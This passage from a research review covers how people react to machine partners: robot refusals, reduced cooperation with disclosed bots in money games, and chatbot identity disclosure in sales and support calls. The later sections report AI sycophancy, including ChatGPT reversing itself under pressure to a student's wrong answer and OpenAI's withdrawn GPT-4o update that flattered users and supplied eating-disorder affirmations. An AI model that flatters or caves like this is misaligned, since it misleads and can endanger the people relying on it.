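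This qualifies the advice to be gentle. The formal reply was the most polite of the four, but it was clearly a refusal. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with chatbots found that people preferred partial compliance to open refusal. Partial compliance is less direct than any of these robot replies, except perhaps the vague one. The difference may be that partial compliance still gives the user some information, which a vague reply does not.

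People also want to hear the moral reason for a refusal. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), 97 people watched videos in which someone told Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. When refusing, Nao gave no reason, a moral reason (the act would be wrong), a practical reason (how likely the act was to fail) or both. Nao put the chance of failure at 10% for pushing the cup, 50% for dropping it and 100% for throwing it. Participants chose their favourite refusal for each of three requests.

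Of the 291 choices, 132 were for the moral reason alone and 126 for both reasons. Only 13 were for the practical reason alone, and 20 were for no reason. The seriousness of the request did not affect the choices. Some participants liked the practical reason because it might stop the person from asking again, while others thought it weakened the moral point. Participants already knew what Nao could physically do, so they learned little from the practical reason.

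### The same act by a robot and a human

People can approve of a refusal and still think that robots should not lecture anyone. In Mott's online survey about robots that respond to sexist remarks, participants broadly agreed that a good response gives the offender a chance to learn, but disagreed about who should give it. Some thought that every team member, including robots, shares the responsibility, while others thought that only leaders should criticise. One 61-year-old woman considered it her duty as a leader to correct her team, but did not want robots to behave like humans.

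People also hold robots and humans to different standards for the same choice. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues had people read about a human or a robot that could save several lives by sacrificing one. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for not making it. Jackson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people blame robots much as they blame each other. Both claims can be true, since people may blame robots as readily as humans but for different choices.

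Researchers therefore can't assume that people expect an act from a machine just because they accept it from a human. An ethicist may judge the sacrifice equally right or wrong in both cases, but people's predictive and normative expectations differ. The same applies to milder acts, such as questioning a client's figures. This is a familiar part of an editor's job, but whether it is part of a writing assistant's job depends on the user.

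### Explaining a refusal

A refusal can be correct for reasons that the user can't see. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such a case with 38 people who played a computer game about fighting fires in a building. The robot was a character on the screen, and it took both the robot and the player to put out some fires. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot didn't come for 30 seconds, because it was helping someone else evacuate.

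The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the rejection first and consider the reason later. Knowing why the robot was absent also didn't help the players put out the fire. Once it returned and worked normally, only the players who had heard "I'm busy" still had reason to doubt its commitment to the team.

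This result fits Burgoon's account of how people interpret a violation. A robot that doesn't come when called could be broken, disobedient or saving somebody's life, and people can tell which from the explanation. The result also suggests that experiments which ask for a rating straight after a refusal, as most chatbot experiments do, may miss much of the benefit of explaining the refusal.

However, the explanation made little difference on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Their trust fell by 6.35 points on average without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the decline without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two declines are nearly the same size. The evidence that explanation helps therefore comes mainly from one question, asked repeatedly and answered by 19 people in each group.

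Some of the difference may be due to tone, because "I'm busy" is curt. The explanation also gave an unusually good reason. In a navigation experiment that Webb and colleagues cite, people regained the most trust when a robot blamed outside circumstances for ignoring their directions, and the least when it admitted a lapse of integrity. An assistant that refuses on principle can't honestly blame circumstances, but it can give its moral reason, and some evidence suggests that this works. According to Hanson and colleagues, Malle and Elizabeth Phillips found in 2023 that robots preserved trust when they justified a difficult moral choice by citing a norm, but not when they only explained accurately what had caused it.

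Webb and colleagues did not measure whether the refusal changed how people worked with the robot. The game required participants to use the robot for some of the fires, so they had to keep cooperating whether or not they trusted it.

### Live, video and text studies

Most of this evidence on refusals comes from people who read about a robot or watched one refuse somebody else. Lawrence's review of research on robots and social norms calls for more live experiments and for measures other than questionnaires. Mott's two experiments used the same requests and replies, so they give some idea of what the videos miss.

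The main difference was that the blunt refusal seemed harsher in person. On a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh), people who had made the request themselves rated it 4.95, while those who watched the video rated it 3.83. Ratings of the other three replies differed by no more than 0.2 points between the two settings. In person, the blunt reply also seemed much more appropriate when the request was to reveal a payment code (5.77) than when it was to insult a teammate (4.45). The video ratings gave no clear evidence of this pattern.

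Videos may therefore be good enough for ranking different wordings but underestimate how negatively people react to a harsh one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the groups differed in other ways. The people who met the robot came from an engineering university and were about 24 on average, compared with 39 for the video group. They also heard all 16 combinations of request and reply, while each person online saw four.

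Live experiments can also record what people do. Lawrence had a robot break social norms during a competitive scavenger hunt by stealing the participant's object, damaging boxes marked "fragile", making a noise in a shared laboratory and using up part of the participant's turn. Participants trusted this robot less and enjoyed the game less than a control group did, and sensors on their hands detected physical changes. Because these acts were plainly wrong, the experiment provides little evidence about reactions to correct behaviour. However, the same sensors and cameras could record reactions to a justified refusal.

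Outside the laboratory, people have more ways to respond. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (Serholt, Pareto and colleagues, 2020) analysed videos of 33 Swedish schoolchildren teaching Pepper a mathematics game in small groups. The robot worked without human control and asked a question each time a child chose a card. Serholt and colleagues traced the awkward moments to the robot's breaches of social norms. Some children changed their behaviour and kept trying, some withdrew from the robot, and others asked an adult or their classmates for help. Classmates and adults who saw the trouble also offered advice or stepped in.

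A rating from the child alone would not have recorded this help, which kept some of the games going. But the sessions took place at school, with two researchers in the room, so the children had little opportunity to stop altogether. They might have abandoned the same robot much sooner at home.

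## Cooperation measured in games played for money

Games played for money let participants stop cooperating, which most of the robot experiments did not, and participants often earn more by stopping. Researchers can therefore measure how much money people will give up for a partner, and whether they give up less when they know the partner is a machine.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, in points worth 8 pence each:

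| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30 each | Player 0, partner 37 |
| Player defects | Player 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

In a single round, a player earns 7 points more by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 17 more if the partner defects. But two players who both defect get 17 points each, when they could have had 30 each by both cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the calculation. In this experiment, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. The player's average earnings are

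cooperating throughout: 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150

defecting throughout: 37 + 17 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 105

If the partner always defects, a player who opens with cooperation and then gives up earns 68, and one who defects from the start earns 85. Cooperating therefore gains 45 points against the first kind of partner and loses 17 against the second. If p is the probability of meeting the first kind, cooperation is the better bet when

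45p > 17(1 − p), or p > 0.27.

Even a selfish player should start by cooperating if they think their partner is more than 27% likely to do the same. The repeated game is useful here because the best choice depends heavily on what the player expects.

Games played for money also have advantages over rating scales. A participant can give a chatbot five stars just to be polite, but loses money by cooperating out of politeness with a partner who defects. The record of choices shows who defected first and whether cooperation recovered.

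But Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that such games model encounters with a machine that somebody else is using, such as another driver's automated car, rather than people's use of their own tools. A player has a reason to exploit the partner, whereas a charity worker who ignores an assistant's accurate note about the budget gains nothing at the assistant's expense and may lose the grant. Players also have no advice to check and usually no option of finding another partner.

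### What disclosure costs

The correct behaviour tested in these games is disclosing that the partner is a machine. Disclosure is accurate and follows the Anthropic rule mentioned in the first section. However, the experimenter usually makes the disclosure before the first move, so it sets the participant's expectations rather than violating them, unlike a customer's discovery halfway through a support chat, which the next section covers.

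People often cooperate less when they believe their partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) calls this "machine penalty" a recurrent finding, citing a 2026 meta-analysis and other work.

The clearest test of disclosure comes from Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. About half the participants in each group received false information about their partner:

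| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner plays. People cooperated more with bots (46% of rounds) than with humans (41%), mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage.

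The gap lasted for all 50 rounds, although participants could see how their partner was behaving. Burgoon's theory predicts that people react better when they are pleasantly surprised, so if participants had expected little from a bot, its cooperation should have improved their reactions, but no such improvement appeared. One possible reason is that the bot adapted too. When people defected, its payoff estimates fell and it made fewer attempts to reach mutual cooperation, which could have helped sustain people's early prejudice.

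The label made no reliable difference in the first round but did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. This is weak evidence against the idea that people simply expected bots to defect, since that expectation should have affected their opening move most. But the estimate for the first round was imprecise, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not report what participants expected.

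They told another 190 people that treating the bot like a human tends to produce better results. These people cooperated no more than people who didn't get the advice. The advice was good, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), but it came without an explanation of why cooperating would earn them more or how the bot would respond to defection.

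Hiding the bot's identity would have avoided the penalty, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept this for better results. A machine can't ask for permission in each case, because the question would reveal what it is, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of deception. The experiment measures how much disclosure reduces cooperation, but it can't settle whether preventing that loss justifies deceiving anyone.

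### Exploitation without surprise

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and they feel free to take advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated these explanations by asking participants in the United States what they expected their partner to do. The games had a single round, so nobody could cooperate merely to protect future earnings.

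In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. 59% expected the human to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to, a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. The evidence from this game is modest because the reported p value of 0.028 for the overall gap in cooperation is one-sided, and the usual two-sided value is about 0.055.

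The trust game gives much stronger evidence. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or hand the decision to the second, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The second player therefore knows that the first has cooperated. When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose the equal split. When it was an AI, only 34% did, although 83% of second players had expected the AI to cooperate.

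Most of these people got the cooperation they expected and exploited it anyway. Cooperation can therefore fall even when no expectation is violated. Lowering or correcting users' expectations would not prevent this kind of loss, because the expectations were already accurate.

Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to test whether people just wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. The cooperation rate was 86% with humans and 80% with the AI, and the difference was not reliable. People were willing to cooperate with the machine when cooperating earned them more.

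Guilt is a more likely explanation. In another game, a partner took a risk for the participant with nothing extra to gain. Of the participants who could then return the favour, 43% did so for a human and 22% for an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a human. People still exploited the AI in a later trust game when they knew that its earnings went to an institution, so a machine's having no use for money may not be the whole reason.

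These results suggest an answer to a question that Bicchieri's account of norms left open in the first section. Participants seem to have had the predictive expectation that supports cooperation, but not to have felt that they owed the machine anything. Yasseri and colleagues similarly distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return them.

### Language models as partners

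The same pattern has appeared with language models. In a large online experiment (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), people showed less fairness, trust and cooperation when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. The interactions had consequences for other people, so the idea that exploiting a machine hurts nobody can't fully explain the result.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds with each of three supposed partners: a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo made all the partners' choices. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the "human" and about 48% with each of the others, and they took longer to decide when they thought they were facing a person.

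With so few participants, the differences between subgroups are hard to interpret. Men cooperated most with the "human", at 58%, and least with the "rule-based" program, at 42%. The published averages imply that women cooperated slightly more with the "rule-based" program than with the "human", which a general reluctance to cooperate with machines would not explain.

In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people can talk to the machine, which neither of these results shows. The participants were 1,152 students in China. Each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and each player sent two messages before choosing. In half of the experiment, the researchers told participants whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The machine was GPT-4, with instructions to be cooperative,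 selfish or fair, where being fair meant considering both players' payoffs but putting its own first.

People cooperated about as much with the fair version as with humans. They cooperated less with both the selfish version, which often broke its promises, and the cooperative version, which almost always kept them. All three versions persuaded people to agree to cooperate, but people broke these agreements more often with machines than with other people. Chat alone therefore did not remove the penalty.

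Participants rated the cooperative version as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners but less intelligent, and still cooperated with it less. Measuring only trust and liking would have led to the opposite conclusion about its effect on cooperation. Liking and competence need to be considered separately here, as with the expert labels and warm metaphors for chatbots.

Wang and colleagues also paid participants for correctly guessing how often others had cooperated. These guesses predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any other measure. They were highest among people who had played the fair version, which suggests that playing it made cooperating with it seem normal. But participants guessed after playing, so they may have assumed that others had behaved as they had.

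### The 2026 reversal

Anwar and Georgalos combined chat with the repeated game. They recruited 234 participants through two British universities' laboratories, and each participant played seven matches. Those paired with GPT-5.2 knew their partner was an AI chatbot.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each match | 72 | 84% |
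| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation before each match raised cooperation by 35 points, and talking before every round raised it little further. With chat, cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI than with another person, but this difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. It is therefore safer to conclude that there was no machine penalty than that people preferred the AI.

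GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in at least 90% of matches in every condition. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of matches, and the human almost always defected first. Many people acted as if they didn't know the model was likely to start by cooperating, or didn't care.

The conversations probably helped by making the consequences of defecting clear. GPT-5.2 often stated a rule, for example that it would cooperate as long as the participant did and stop after a defection. Such rules are much more specific than the advice that failed in 2019. A player who believes the rule can see that cooperation pays, even without feeling any obligation to the machine.

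### Explaining the reversal

The earlier experiments differ from this one in several respects at once:

| Experiment | Rounds with each partner | Chat | Cooperation with a declared machine, compared with a declared human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | At least 50 | No | About 10 points lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 1 | No | 13 points lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | 50 | No | About 6 points lower |
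| Wang and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Similar for the fair version, lower for the others |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 5 on average | Yes | 8 points higher, but uncertain |

Communication is the most obvious candidate. Three of the four conditions in 2026 used the same model with different amounts of chat, so they provide direct evidence that chat raises cooperation with a machine. But the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster and the other two played in Birmingham, so some of the apparent effect of chat could come from differences between the students. Those differences probably can't explain all of a 35-point gap, but they could explain all of the 8-point gap between AI and human partners.

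Whether chat removed a machine penalty is a separate question, because Anwar and Georgalos had no group of human pairs playing without chat. If h is the percentage of rounds in which such a group would have cooperated, the amount by which chat improved the machine's position relative to a human is

(85 − 76) − (49 − h) = h − 40.

If h were 60, the machine would have had an 11-point penalty without chat, and chat would have more than removed it. If h were 40, the machine would already have been ahead without chat, and chat would not have changed its relative position. An earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, using the same payoffs, found only 26% cooperation between humans without chat. But their players received inaccurate signals about each other's choices 10% of the time, which makes cooperation harder, so that figure can't be used for h.

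The machine's behaviour may also matter. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated first and answered defection with defection, which made it more predictable than most people. This could explain why it did as well as a human, but not why chat had such a large effect, since its opening moves were much the same with and without chat. Predictability also doesn't always lead people to cooperate. In the Chinese experiment, people exploited the cooperative version of GPT-4 even though it was the most predictable partner. They could do so safely because they never met the same partner twice, while someone who exploited GPT-5.2 faced its response in the next round.

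Researchers need to put different labels on the same partner to separate the effect of its behaviour from the effect of its identity. Ishowo-Oloko's and Jiang's experiments did this, but without chat. In the 2026 experiment, human partners had a different label from the AI and could also play differently. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with a human, to allow for delays in the AI's replies.

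People may also expect more of AI in 2026 than they did in 2019. These experiments can't test this, because none repeated an earlier design with new participants, and Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask people what they expected the AI to do. Higher expectations may not be enough to increase cooperation. Participants in 2021 expected machines to cooperate about as often as humans, but still exploited them. In Jiang's experiment, 23 of the 30 participants used language models almost every day, but the group still cooperated less with partners labelled as machines.

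The rules of the game probably explain part of the difference. In a single round, defecting always earns the player more, so people cooperate only out of a sense of obligation or fairness, which they seem to feel less towards machines. In a repeated game, cooperation can be in the player's own interest. But repetition alone can't explain the difference, because the penalty appeared in both of the 50-round experiments without chat. The penalty may have been absent in 2026 because players had both repeated rounds with the same partner and a chat in which to agree how to play them.

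The participants may matter as much as the rules. In their 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma they had used in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The lower cooperation with AI found in the United States is therefore not universal, and British students might have shown a smaller drop even without chat.

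## Surveys of expectations and observations of deployed assistants

Most of the game experiments recorded what people did but not what they had expected. Surveys can measure what people think a machine will do and what they think it should do, but respondents lose nothing if they later act differently from how they answered. Companies that run assistants can observe how people act in sales calls, support apps and chat logs, but they seldom know what those users had expected.

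### What people expect and what they want

For *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) interviewed 13 students about social robots, asking first about their expectations and then about their wishes. Eight expected robots to be incapable of empathy, while six wanted them to have it. Students mentioned helpfulness only as a wish, but they mentioned mathematical skill, a store of knowledge and proactive thinking only as expectations.

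The note about the charity worker's budget is an example of proactive thinking. If users of writing assistants resemble these students, some of them may expect such a note without wanting it. If it annoyed them, it would be a negative confirmation in Burgoon's theory, not a violation, because they expected it. Thirteen interviews are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show why questionnaires need separate questions about what users expect and what they want.

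Horstmann and Krämer also surveyed 433 people online to find out where expectations of robots come from. Only 10.6% had ever met a social robot, but respondents remembered an average of nine out of 25 robots from films and television series. People with more experience of robots, mostly through fiction and media reports, expected robots to be more skilled. Fiction and media reports counted for more in the statistical model than contact with real robots did. People who expected more skill were also more likely to expect robots in their own lives.

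In the model, experience shapes expectations, but a single survey can't rule out the reverse, since people who expect a lot from robots may watch more films about them. The films also hadn't convinced respondents that robots have feelings. On a five-point scale of what robots can do, respondents rated machine-like skills 3.56 on average and humanlike ones 1.56. Users of chat assistants can also draw on their own experience, so films probably have less influence on whether they expect a refusal or a correction.

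### Norms for machines that act for people

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured what people think others approve of, which Bicchieri distinguishes from their own opinions. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were in two economic games, and could earn a bonus by giving the same rating as most other participants. The bonus gave them a reason to report the shared norm even if they disagreed with it.

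In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom considered someone dividing £10 with a stranger, who either chose the split or let a language model choose it. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when the model chose them, including the equal split, which they rated about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

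A machine can therefore do what the norm requires and get less approval than a person would for doing the same. One possible reason is that people dislike the delegation itself, because someone who hands a moral decision to software has avoided making it. The experiment can't test this, since it had no group in which the person delegated the decision to another human.

The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, used a game in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who rejects an unfair offer gives up their own share to enforce fairness. Participants did not rate rejections as reliably less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf. People may therefore accept machines that refuse on principle. But the model in this game rejects a stranger's offer for the person it represents,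 whereas an assistant that won't write a false sentence about an audit is refusing a request from the person it works for.

Participants also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer gave the recipient more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted the largest difference for stingy offers. One explanation is that people consider it rude to reject a generous offer from another person. Rejecting one from a machine may seem less rude because people feel they owe machines nothing, as the experiments on the machine penalty suggest.

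### Wanting the truth and recognising it

People say they want assistants to be accurate. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 American users about three rules for how a model should respond to information that contradicts what it has learned. The model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, change it more when the new claim is closer to the truth, and keep its answer if it was already right. On average, users agreed with all three rules and said they would trust and use a model less if it broke them.

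The third rule is close to what an assistant does when it maintains a correct claim under pressure. But the survey described the situation from outside, so respondents knew that the model was right. In a real disagreement, the user often thinks the assistant is wrong, so someone could sincerely endorse the rule in a survey and still resent an assistant for following it.

Users may also fail to notice when a model breaks the rules. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, and found that they followed the first two rules hardly better than chance. The models gave a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability. People used these models anyway, but their survey answers may still have been sincere, because a user who sees only the final answer can't tell how the model weighed its sources.

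An older study shows how this can affect ratings. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) had 23 regular users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa talk to it in a laboratory in 2019 and rate its replies from one to five. One participant asked for the highest point in the Seattle area and gave a five to Alexa's answer that the highest point in Seattle was Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. Another asked for the weather in Mordor, a fictional place, and gave a five when Alexa reported the weather in Vidor, Texas.

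The researchers identified only seven replies as possibly untrue, too few for the average rating of 4.71 to mean much. But the two examples show that a user can value accuracy and still reward an inaccurate answer. An assistant that questioned whether Mordor exists would have been more accurate, but might have scored lower. A developer could reduce this problem by giving raters a way to check the facts, though that wouldn't help where users prefer flattery without mistaking it for good advice, as some did in the laboratory.

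Participants particularly disliked it when Alexa started an exchange or made an unrequested suggestion. Panfili and colleagues, who worked for Amazon, proposed a rule that human initiative takes priority in conversations with machines. This suggests users may also dislike the budget note, which was unrequested too. However, the note is a line of text below a finished document, so it doesn't interrupt the user as a spoken suggestion does, and the participants weren't at risk of losing a grant.

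Users may be used to current assistants telling them what they want to hear on some subjects. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If users come to expect agreement on these two subjects, frank advice will surprise them more there. This is a guess, because the analysis measured Claude's behaviour and not users' reactions.

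### Disclosure in real calls and messages

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

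That figure is a proportion of the undisclosed chatbot's sales, not percentage points. For example, if inexperienced workers sold to five customers in 100, the undisclosed chatbot would sell to about 20 and the disclosed one to about four. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as well as an expert, and with disclosure it sold slightly less than inexperienced workers did.

Customers were randomly assigned to hear the disclosure, so it almost certainly caused the drop. Those who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They could have reacted this way because the disclosure violated their expectations, since most people who answered a sales call in 2019 would have expected a human. They could equally have disliked talking to a machine however much warning they had.

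*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the researchers varied when customers learned that the caller wasn't human, and that later disclosure reduced the loss of sales. If surprise were the main cause of the loss, later disclosure should have increased it, because customers had by then spent a whole conversation assuming that the caller was human. But a customer who has already decided to buy can't easily act on the news, so the smaller loss doesn't show that customers minded less.

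It does give companies a commercial reason to delay disclosure. Early disclosure may make customers more forgiving, but a company benefits only if those customers stay on the line. Buying a financial product over the phone is cooperation with the seller, and a customer who declines may be no worse off.

A trial with truck drivers in China found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan report on 11,000 drivers who received calls from a chatbot offering them loads to carry. Some calls opened with a disclosure. Some used a more humanlike way of speaking, with interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "that, uh". The estimates in Xu and colleagues' online appendix give these differences from a plain call without disclosure, in percentage points:

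| Type of call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who seemed willing to take a load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 |
| Humanlike speech | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Humanlike speech and disclosure | +1.8 | +15.0 |

Disclosure reduced responses by 11 points when the chatbot spoke plainly and by about 5.5 points (7.3 − 1.8) when it sounded more human. It did not reliably change willingness in either case. Perhaps most of the drivers who dropped out after the disclosure would have turned down the load anyway. Drivers also gave more information to the humanlike chatbot, which is another form of cooperation.

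The two trials differ in too many ways to say why the effects are so unequal. A driver looking for work has more reason to keep listening than someone who receives an unexpected sales pitch. The disclosure in the Chinese trial was also easy to miss, because the chatbot introduced itself as "an AI customer service" and then said it was the company's dispatcher, which sounds like a person's job. Adding hesitations to its speech may have made the disclosure even less clear. If so, this apparent remedy worked partly because fewer drivers understood that they were talking to an AI.

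People who want emotional support may have a better reason to care who is replying. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on Koko, an app where users describe something stressful and strangers reply. All 1,284 users received replies written by other users, but the app told about a third of them that the reply came from a robot. Among users who rated their reply, 51.6% of those told it came from a robot called it good, compared with 60.6% of those who knew a person had written it.

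The disclosure was false, so the study tests the effect of believing a machine wrote the message, not the effect of an honest assistant. The wording also differed, because the supposed robot said it was "just a robot" and still learning, which the researchers hoped would make users more lenient. Modest descriptions had helped the travel bot in the experiment on metaphors, but here the modesty either didn't help enough or made users look for faults.

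Morris and colleagues suggest that the effort behind a supportive message may matter as much as its words. If so, the lower rating isn't simply prejudice, because a user who learns that a stranger took the time to write has received something a machine can't supply with the same sentences. The experiment recorded only whether users rated a message good, ok or bad, not whether they followed the advice or came back to the app.

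### Students' conversations with ChatGPT

Chat logs record what people do over months when no researcher sets the task. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 undergraduates at an American university donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The main finding is that when ChatGPT apologised to students more often, they used it more the following week. Ammari and colleagues explain this with Burgoon's theory, arguing that students don't expect a chatbot to admit and correct a mistake, so a visible repair is a positive violation.

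In one exchange, ChatGPT marked three of four statements as true and then gave the total as two. When the student asked if it hadn't said three, ChatGPT apologised and corrected the number, and the student thanked it. Unlike the chatbot Drew in the laboratory experiment, ChatGPT corrected itself only after the student had found the error.

The statistics behind the main finding are weaker evidence than the example. Two researchers sorted 1,882 messages into 42 narrow types, and GPT-4o then labelled the full set. Its labels agreed well with human labels on the five broad categories, but the researchers don't report agreement for the narrow types. The main finding depends on one narrow type, apologies, and the broad category containing it had the lowest agreement of the five.

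The label also doesn't distinguish a repair from an apology. In one conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised 15 times without producing working code, and the student gave up. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their model applies the label to all 15. The label wouldn't distinguish an apology for an error from an apology for a correct answer either. In another conversation, ChatGPT reversed itself three times under pressure and ended on the student's wrong choice. This is sycophancy, although the student could see it as a repair.

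A busy week could produce the same pattern even if apologies had no effect. Students with a large assignment send more messages, receive more apologies, and are likely to still be working on it the following week. The regression includes the other types of message, which may account for some of this, but Ammari and colleagues accept that a heavy assignment period could still confound the result.

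They also modelled how long students kept using ChatGPT, but the analysis has 23 explanatory variables for 36 students, far too many for reliable estimates. Some of its results imply that a type of message cut the risk of stopping by 99%. Students may also have kept using ChatGPT after donating their records, so the end of a record wasn't necessarily the end of use. The estimates are too unreliable to support any conclusion about which replies keep people using an assistant.

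Another problem with the interpretation in terms of violated expectations is that nobody asked the students what they expected. The researchers inferred both the expectation and the student's judgement of it from the student's next message, after they had the statistical results. This kind of after-the-fact inference makes Burgoon's theory seem able to explain anything. It is also hard to believe that students are still surprised by an apology after the tenth one in a conversation.

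Individual exchanges are more informative, because some show how students reacted when ChatGPT correctly said that it couldn't do something. One student asked it to answer an interview question about why it was qualified for a job, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how *they* could answer the question, and got an outline and then a sample answer. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book, which it said it couldn't see. The student replied with a one-word insult and left. Only the first student could easily get the result by rephrasing the request.

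### Protests over GPT-4o and GPT-5

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, and three days later the company began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

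In this case the assistant's incorrect behaviour was to be too pleasing, and users still objected. Yet the same article reports that before the update's release, users in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups, rated it favourably, although some of OpenAI's own testers thought it seemed "off". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the same post, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

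OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the twentieth. Under Burgoon's theory, existing users could also have been reacting to a sudden change from the GPT-4o they knew. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave good ratings. If the two groups had opposite tastes from the start, the complaints don't show that anyone's opinion changed.

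The number of complaints doesn't show how many users disliked the flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 50,000 people posting complaints would have been 0.01% of them. The silence of the rest doesn't mean they approved, because some will have disliked the flattery without writing about it, and others will have stopped using ChatGPT. Complaints come from the people who care most, but they can still alert a developer to a problem that its tests missed.

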